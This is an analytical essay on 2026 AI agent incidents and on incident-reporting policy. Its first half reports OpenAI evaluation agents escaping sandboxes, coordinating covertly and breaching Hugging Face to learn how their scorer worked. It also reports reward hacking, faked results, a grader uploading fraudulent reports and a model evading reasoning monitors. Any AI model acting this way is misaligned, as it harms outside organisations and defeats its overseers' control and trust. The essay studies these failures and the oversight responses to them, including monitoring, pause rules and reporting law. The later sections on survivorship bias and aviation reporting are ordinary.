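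OpenAI discovered only then that the agents had taken control. It rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet by another route. The Comet's engineers made a similar mistake in 1954, when they dealt with every danger they could think of and put the aircraft back into service without knowing why one had been lost.

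OpenAI had also kept training the model. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use. The leaders responsible for incident response still had not understood what the first board meant.

### The break-in and who noticed it

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Once the agents were on the internet, they found exposed login details. On 11 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only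 customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to the evaluations.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a timeline retold by Dubach. It announced the attack three days later and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

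OpenAI found the connection because its agents had also attacked its own systems. On 19 July an alert led its staff to agents that were taking over internal systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell from them who was running the agents. Each company needed the other's records to work out what had happened.

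### How many agents, and why

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

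A simple calculation shows why communication made such a difference. Suppose that each of 10,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

but on average only five get out. If they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell all the others how. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also divided up work and ran experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing but give the others useful information. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

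The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face thought they wanted reference solutions to the tasks, and OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing answers was a minor motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce a passing answer without solving the task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an improperly obtained answer. They were wrong about what the scorer checked, but they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked.

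Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the agents' motive because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from its record of their actions. The motive matters for prevention because a company can store answers more securely if agents are only trying to get them, but if agents are trying to influence whatever judges them, they could target any system they connect with the scoring.

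On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. They also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

### OpenAI's explanation and its changes

OpenAI attributed the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

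The company also found that training had encouraged this behaviour. It had used reinforcement learning, the same kind of score-based training that had taught ChatGPT to flatter. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, gained access to the hidden original and copied it, and the automated grader rewarded the copy. The problem is worse on impossible tasks, where only cheating can earn a reward.

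Even rare cheating can spread in this way. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of cheating by 10%. Cheating will make up half of all attempts after about 48 rounds (the solution to 1.1ⁿ = 99). These numbers are invented, but OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that produced the research model. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, while the more serious kinds rose sharply.

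To make escape harder, OpenAI now requires agents doing risky work to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with far less access to the internet. To catch bad behaviour sooner, it has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised to penalise bad behaviour in training and to decide in advance who has the authority to stop a run.

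OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but its engineers made the estimate already knowing what to look for. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. The rule about pausing is therefore probably more useful than the extra monitoring. OceanGate's Titan also had sensors, but nobody had decided which reading would stop the next dive.

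OpenAI also reported a preliminary finding that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about research runs, where OpenAI often leaves those protections out.

### What the outside investigators could not settle

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. But they spent only six days at the company, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. They did not examine the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's remedies, and they could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the model.

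The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They checked what they could of its analysis, found errors, and said they could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the records contained results that agents had faked, but only in small tests, as far as the investigators could tell.

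The scale of the message board is well established, but the explanation of how the agents came to behave this way rests mostly on OpenAI's own work. Before the investigation, METR had set out what a full inquiry should cover. According to The Decoder, its questions included which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thought answering them could take weeks or months. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the research model as Sir Arnold Hall could test the Comet, when he had a cabin of his own to test to destruction.

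### Incidents found by looking back

After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and evaluation attempts. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, wrote that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting such incidents. By 16 October the list had grown to 19 incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

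Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had similarly breached three organisations, the first in April, during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

| Event | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | from April 2026 | disclosed 30 July |
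| OpenAI's agents leave notes for one another and reach the internet | May | partly seen in late May; disclosed in August |
| OpenAI's agents edit a public wiki | 24 May to 22 June | a moderator noticed in June |
| An OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government website | June | disclosed in October |
| An OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | found in September; disclosed in October |
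| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
| An OpenAI grading model tries to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | disclosed by 16 October |

In the hospital case, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds after the website had refused its request. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. Forlini reports that the automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. As the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in September, a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, making it more likely next time. OpenAI says it has since improved its graders, but a grader itself misbehaved in the October incident.

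These dates also show why a fall in the number of known incidents doesn't prove progress. Suppose half of all incidents take more than two months to come to light. A count made in mid-October would then include only about half of those from mid-August, and August would look safer than June even if nothing had changed. Faster detection would shrink this gap, but a more thorough search would raise the count for every month. To tell whether agents are behaving better, OpenAI would have to use the same method to search equal samples of records from before and after its changes.

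The public list is also incomplete. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its agents had been involved in unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report relayed by Slashdot in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents but made only 27 public. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. But even the 19 incidents on OpenAI's own October list make the word "rare" in its August explanation harder to accept. The Hugging Face breach may have been exceptional in scale, but it was fairly common for agents to cheat and get around restrictions.

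### Did the lessons hold?

On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind the breach. In August, it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for danger in cybersecurity. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

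On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before a person intervened.

If that account is right, OpenAI had fixed the detection half of the problem. In July it had taken more than a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company, and now it learned within minutes that one had left its sandbox. The harm was also much smaller. But under OpenAI's plan, staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false. According to the August report, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answered an alert, so the company knew about this kind of gap before 20 September.

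OpenAI stopped the affected run and promised to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

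This is the best evidence that OpenAI had learned something. The tests found the same kind of fault as the one behind the breach, and OpenAI acted before the public had access to the model. In April 2025, by contrast, it released the flattering version of ChatGPT even though expert testers had said something felt wrong.

A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning, which OpenAI had made a central part of its remedy. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they could see the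 model's actions as well as its reasoning, so the remedy still worked, but by a smaller margin.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that by December the company was routinely testing whether agents attack systems outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Both tests correspond to things that went wrong in July. The post also acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one study, the models that reasoned most about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the results are still useful.

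OpenAI also gave outsiders more access in November, when it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which it could not have done in August. But Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Inc. Russia.

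### The charge of normalized deviance

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies are drifting towards disaster through the normalization of deviance, as NASA did before Challenger. They describe four mechanisms. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. Past success gives false assurance. Under what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything. Finally, overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee.

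They illustrate these mechanisms with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally and could not make sense of an unfamiliar combination of them. Boeing had gradually given more power to a piece of flight software that relied on a single sensor, while its own employees did much of the safety checking on the regulator's behalf.

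Structural secrecy fits the months before the breach very well. A research team saw agents using the message board in May, and responders saw it in June, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know what it meant. OpenAI's habit of treating misalignment as a research matter helps explain why. Weak oversight fits too, since OpenAI chose which questions the outside investigators could answer.

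There is less evidence for the other two mechanisms. California accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety, which the company denies. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. They may have judged the activity harmless because nothing bad had happened, which would be normalization of deviance, or they may not have understood it. The break-in came only about two months after the first note on the message board, whereas NASA had more than four years to get used to damaged O-rings and formally accepted the damage many times.

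If press reports are accurate, some warnings reached OpenAI's leaders, so structural secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board over several years, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The concerns included how many employees could read internal documents, but not agents escaping from tests. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate systems. In August, according to one source, it moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work.

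The argument's main weakness is its choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Estimating the danger would also require looking for the mechanisms in organisations that did not fail. Suppose that 10% of organisations are heading for disaster, and that all four mechanisms are present in 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Finding all four in a company would then raise its estimated risk only from 10% to about 11%.

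Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. They take this as a sign that the problem is general. But those industries also have low accident rates, so the dynamics must often be present without causing a disaster, perhaps because regulation and independent investigation keep them in check. This is better evidence for the paper's recommendations, which include an independent investigator modeled on the NTSB, than for a prediction of disaster.

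The companies' decisions to stop work also count against the charge. An organisation that had come to accept its agents' escapes would not have shelved a finished model because of them. NASA's managers, by contrast, waived their own launch constraint for six flights in a row. OpenAI's first pause is stronger evidence than its later ones, because the company withdrew the long-running model from its own staff without any public pressure. By the time of the later pauses, it faced angry victims and politicians.

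Still, pausing can become routine too. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI in thezvi for that first pause and for describing it in detail, but added, "We have become numb to all this." He meant that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned release. The standard a model has to meet before work resumes is what matters. When OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra, it is comparing the new model with one it has already accepted, much as NASA compared each eroded O-ring with earlier ones. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring new evidence of safety for every generation, whatever happened with the last. OpenAI could come closer to that by publishing, before it tests its next model, how often an agent may exceed its authority before the company holds the model back.

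## Failures missing from the record: from wartime bombers to AI incident reports

OpenAI found many of its agents' 2026 escapes and break-ins only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face breach. Until then, anyone studying the company's known incidents had an incomplete list. The gaps in such lists are seldom random. Failures go missing because the people involved died, went out of business or kept quiet, and anyone who judges by the remaining cases risks survivorship bias.

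### The bombers that did not return

In the Second World War, the American military could count bullet holes only on the aircraft that came back. In about 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out how to use those counts to estimate what had happened to the rest. The group did calculations for the armed forces. The Center for Naval Analyses published his memoranda in 1980, thirty years after his death, as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

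In Wald's first example, 400 bombers fly a mission and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The returning planes have taken 102 hits between them, and none of those hits brought a plane down. To find out how dangerous a hit really is, Wald had to make some assumptions:

- Enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, so 80 planes took at least one hit.
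- A hit is equally likely to bring down a plane however many it has already taken.
- No plane took more than five hits.
- The mission was typical, so chance variation does not matter.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, gives a derivation that is easier to follow than Wald's own. It starts with the most damaged planes and works backwards. Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a hit. Two planes came home with five hits, so 2/*q* planes must have taken a fifth hit. Every plane that survived its fourth hit either came home with four, as two did, or went on to take a fifth. The number that took a fourth hit is therefore (2 + 2/*q*)/*q*. Continuing in this way to the first hit, which 80 planes took, gives

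32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The only solution between 0 and 1 is *q* ≈ 0.851, so a single hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. We can use that figure to estimate what happened to the missing planes, at least on average.

| Hit | Planes that took it | Planes it brought down | Planes that came home without another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.0 | 11.9 | 32 |
| 2nd | 36.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
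| 3rd | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

About 12 of the 20 lost planes were downed by their first hit. The whole force took about 134 hits, 32 of them on the lost planes, which nobody could examine.

The assumption that earlier damage makes no difference is the least realistic. Wald showed that if each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before, the risk from the first hit is at most 15%. In another example, he supposed that each hit cut the chance of surviving the next by 10 to 20%, which put the risk from the first hit between about 3% and 16%.

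Wald also estimated which parts of a plane were the most vulnerable. In an invented example, planes survived 85% of all hits. The engines made up 26.9% of the plane's surface but had only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes. If gunfire had been spread evenly over the surface, some of the planes with damaged engines must have been lost. The chance of surviving a hit on an engine was

0.85 × 0.193/0.269 ≈ 0.61

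so 39% of engine hits brought a plane down. The fuselage had the most holes, 78 out of 202, but a hit there brought down only 5% of planes.

Casselman found little evidence for the popular story, in which officers wanted to put armour where they saw the most holes and Wald told them to put it where they saw the fewest. The memoranda contain no advice about armour, although W. Allen Wallis, who ran the group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

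Wald could not have found the vulnerable parts from the returning planes alone. If all their holes were in the wings, the enemy might have hit only wings, or planes hit elsewhere might never have returned. To tell which was true, he needed to know where bullets would land if no planes were lost, and he suggested firing dummy bullets to find out. He also needed to know how many planes had set out. Anyone who wants to correct for missing failures needs similar information from outside the record.

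### Companies that went out of business

Managers who copy successful companies have the same problem. Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that the companies people can observe are those that survived, while many others have disappeared. A risky practice may seem profitable among the survivors even if it has no effect on average profits.

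In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 companies are cautious and earn 5% a year. The other 500 each make one large bet. Half of them earn 25% and the other half lose 15%, so their average is also 5%. The losers then close. A researcher who surveys the remaining 750 companies will find that the risk-takers earned 25% and the cautious ones 5%, and that all of the 250 most profitable companies had taken the risk. If the winners had earned only 15%, the average return on the bet would have been zero, but the survey would still show risk-takers earning three times as much as cautious companies.

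Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004). The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics. Denrell thought that people would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project costs most when its founder refuses to give up and persuades others to pay for it. He made a similar objection to business books that recommend concentrating on one core product. These books list successful companies that did so, but Kodak and Xerox were also focused, and some focused companies have done badly for long periods.

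Petroski warned against copying success because a successful design can contain hidden flaws. Denrell's argument applies even when the design has no hidden flaw, because the person copying it cannot see how often the same choice ended badly. But Denrell conceded that adding the failures to the record is not enough to reveal what causes success. Chance affects every company's results, and people tend to call the same decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turned out. A list of only failures can also mislead, as the chart of damaged O-rings did on the night before Challenger's launch.

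### TWA Flight 514

Airlines have an advantage over Wald because most crews who make a dangerous mistake survive to describe it, but their accounts help only if they reach other crews.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach while it was still far from the runway. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were crossing, but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower. Controllers, however, expected the pilots to stay above the terrain. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

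Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the mistake through an internal programme that United had just set up for that purpose. United then warned its other pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

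1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what happened. The form has a separate strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. Experienced analysts read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it.
3. The analysts may telephone the person who sent the report to ask for details.
4. NASA sends the strip back as proof of filing and removes anything that could identify the people involved.
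5. Reports that the analysts have processed in full go into a public database.

The system also gives people a selfish reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from somebody else. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not apply if the FAA has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the report as evidence in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

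#### Why the counts are not rates

NASA has received about two million reports, but it warns users not to judge how common a problem is by the number of reports about it. People choose whether to report, and the database does not record how many flights had no trouble.

If one airline's pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 5% of them, while another's make 200 and report half, the database will contain 50 reports from the first airline and 100 from the second. The second will look twice as dangerous, although its pilots made only a fifth as many errors. The bias can also change over time. If controllers get equipment that catches altitude errors automatically, pilots have more reason to seek the protection of a report. The number of reports will then rise even if pilots are flying more accurately than before.

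The reports do provide a rough minimum for how often a mistake happens. If 50 separate crews say they misread the same chart, about 50 crews probably did, and possibly many more. For a specific hazard, that is often all an airline needs to know. TWA's pilots could have learned about Mount Weather from a single report by United's crew, without any estimate of how often crews made the mistake.

### Failed experiments in AI research

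AI companies and researchers announce successful methods far more often than failed ones, which can greatly distort the published record. Suppose 20 teams test a useless training method, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one team sees an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one team does and only that team publishes, readers will see its success but not the 19 failures.

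In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made an exception by including a short section on two unsuccessful attempts in its paper on R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering.

One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether a given step was correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped earlier AI systems master board games. It explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. But there are vastly more ways to continue a sentence than a board game. When the researchers limited the search to keep it manageable, it tended to settle on poor answers. They also found it difficult to train a model to judge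 unfinished answers.

DeepSeek's section on its failed methods could save other teams time because it says where each method broke down. But it gives no measurements, and DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not show that the methods could never work. By Duhem's reasoning, the fault might have been in any of the choices the researchers made. A reader who concludes from the section that the methods don't work might abandon one that only needed a better scoring model.

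### Counting AI incidents

Researchers and governments have begun to keep databases of AI failures that affect the public. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had collected reports on 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents and sorted them into 23 types of harm and risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a largely automated tracker that was adding about 330 incident reports a month. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs a site where companies can share incidents confidentially.

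The public databases depend heavily on news reports, so their totals partly reflect what journalists find interesting. They mostly record harm that has already happened and contain few near misses. *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025) reported that the Future Society, a non-profit, wanted a national database to which companies would report incidents directly. The article compared this with how the US government already tracks aviation incidents.

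Counting AI incidents consistently requires a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. It proposed including both events that caused real harm and events that could have. Totals depend heavily on the definition. An executive at a security company wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI developers had disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. By his own tally of company reports and documented cases, the number was probably over 80.

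A method that ecologists use to count fish can sometimes estimate how many incidents both developers and outsiders have missed. Suppose developers search their logs and find 40 cases in which agents reached outside systems. Separately, victims and independent researchers find 20 cases, 10 of which are also on the developers' list. The developers found half of the outsiders' cases, so they probably found about half of all cases. The total would then be about 80, with about 30 on neither list.

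Like Wald's estimate, this one depends on an assumption about data nobody has, namely that the two searches were independent. If both searches were better at finding large, noisy attacks, the true total would be higher than the estimate. The method also requires knowing when entries on the two lists describe the same event. That can be difficult. Hugging Face, for example, detected an attack by AI agents but could not tell whose agents they were.

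### What developers must report

Governments began to require reports from AI developers in 2025. The table gives the main rules at the end of 2026.

| Where | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
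| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| United States, federal law | Companies with publicly traded shares | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | 4 business days after deciding that an incident matters |

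Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* summarises the California law, which the governor signed in September 2025. Developers send their reports to the state's emergency services office. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, gives autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by a model as examples of reportable incidents. The actual definition is narrower. It covers:

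- tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or stealing them, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk

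AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, but nobody was hurt. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. An aviation rule with a similar threshold would not have required anyone to report United's near miss in 1974.

OpenAI did notify the European authorities. But GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry. American federal law required even less. Channel NewsAsia's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless the incident involves something like a data breach or harm to consumers.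 The four-day rule for investors did not apply to OpenAI because its shares were not publicly traded.

GovAI recommended that lawmakers extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. These changes would cover most of the known incidents of 2026. GovAI also recommended independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules about which data developers must preserve. Without such rules, a company may delete records that investigators need. GovAI proposed trial "safe harbours" to encourage candid early reports, and follow-up to check that developers had fixed the problem and that others had learned from it.

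AI companies already share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could give developers a way to warn one another, which the airlines lacked in 1974. It is unclear how much the companies use it.

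New York's law has other gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that it identifies dangerous models by the computing power and money spent on training them, although the danger from an agent depends more on what it is allowed to do and where it runs. A law aimed at developers also works badly for open models, because anyone can download and run them where the developer cannot see what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

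#### Federal steps in October 2026

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic did not detect the false tip for 72 days, according to TechRadar, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there.

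The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that reporting such incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the report of this statement mentioned no penalties or way to check compliance.

A week later, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident even though they did no obvious damage. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions would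 not count, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed.

The practices ask developers to share both kinds of event with the government, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that sharing is voluntary. The White House had called reporting a duty, but the detailed guidance left it to the companies. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September does not close this gap, because it carries no penalties and lets them keep their audit results private, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

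A bill in Congress would require developers of designated models to report, within seven days, events such as an attempt to evade human oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. They could send a short first report and add details later. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

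### The case against broad duties

A duty to report every near miss could bury the important reports. AI agents attempt enormous numbers of tasks, and many agents try something forbidden that a safeguard blocks. Suppose a government office receives 10,000 reports, 20 of which describe a new and serious danger. If its screeners recognise 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they will pass on 517 reports, of which only 18 matter. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower approach for reports to investors, in which regulators define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures, so that companies disclose only those.

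NASA handles a similarly large number of aviation reports by reading them all quickly and processing only some in full. That works partly because a retired pilot can usually tell from a page of text why a close call was dangerous. Few people have comparable experience with AI agents, and the relevant evidence may be thousands of pages of an agent's actions and reasoning.

Candid reports also create legal risks for the companies that write them. As Hoefer points out, a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer wants to learn. California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to incidents that the company had disclosed to investigators but not to the public. A company's lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible. They may even discourage a thorough search, since a company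 that must report only what it has discovered need not report what it never looked for. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some of those it covers a reason to avoid reporting.

A safe harbour could reduce this problem, but copying aviation's would be difficult. NASA's system protects individual pilots and controllers who make honest mistakes. An AI company decides how much to spend on safeguards, so waiving its penalties would be more like excusing an airline for poor maintenance. The protection in aviation also excludes accidents and does not stop victims from suing. Under the same limits, an AI developer whose agents had broken into another company would still have good reason to worry about what it put in writing.

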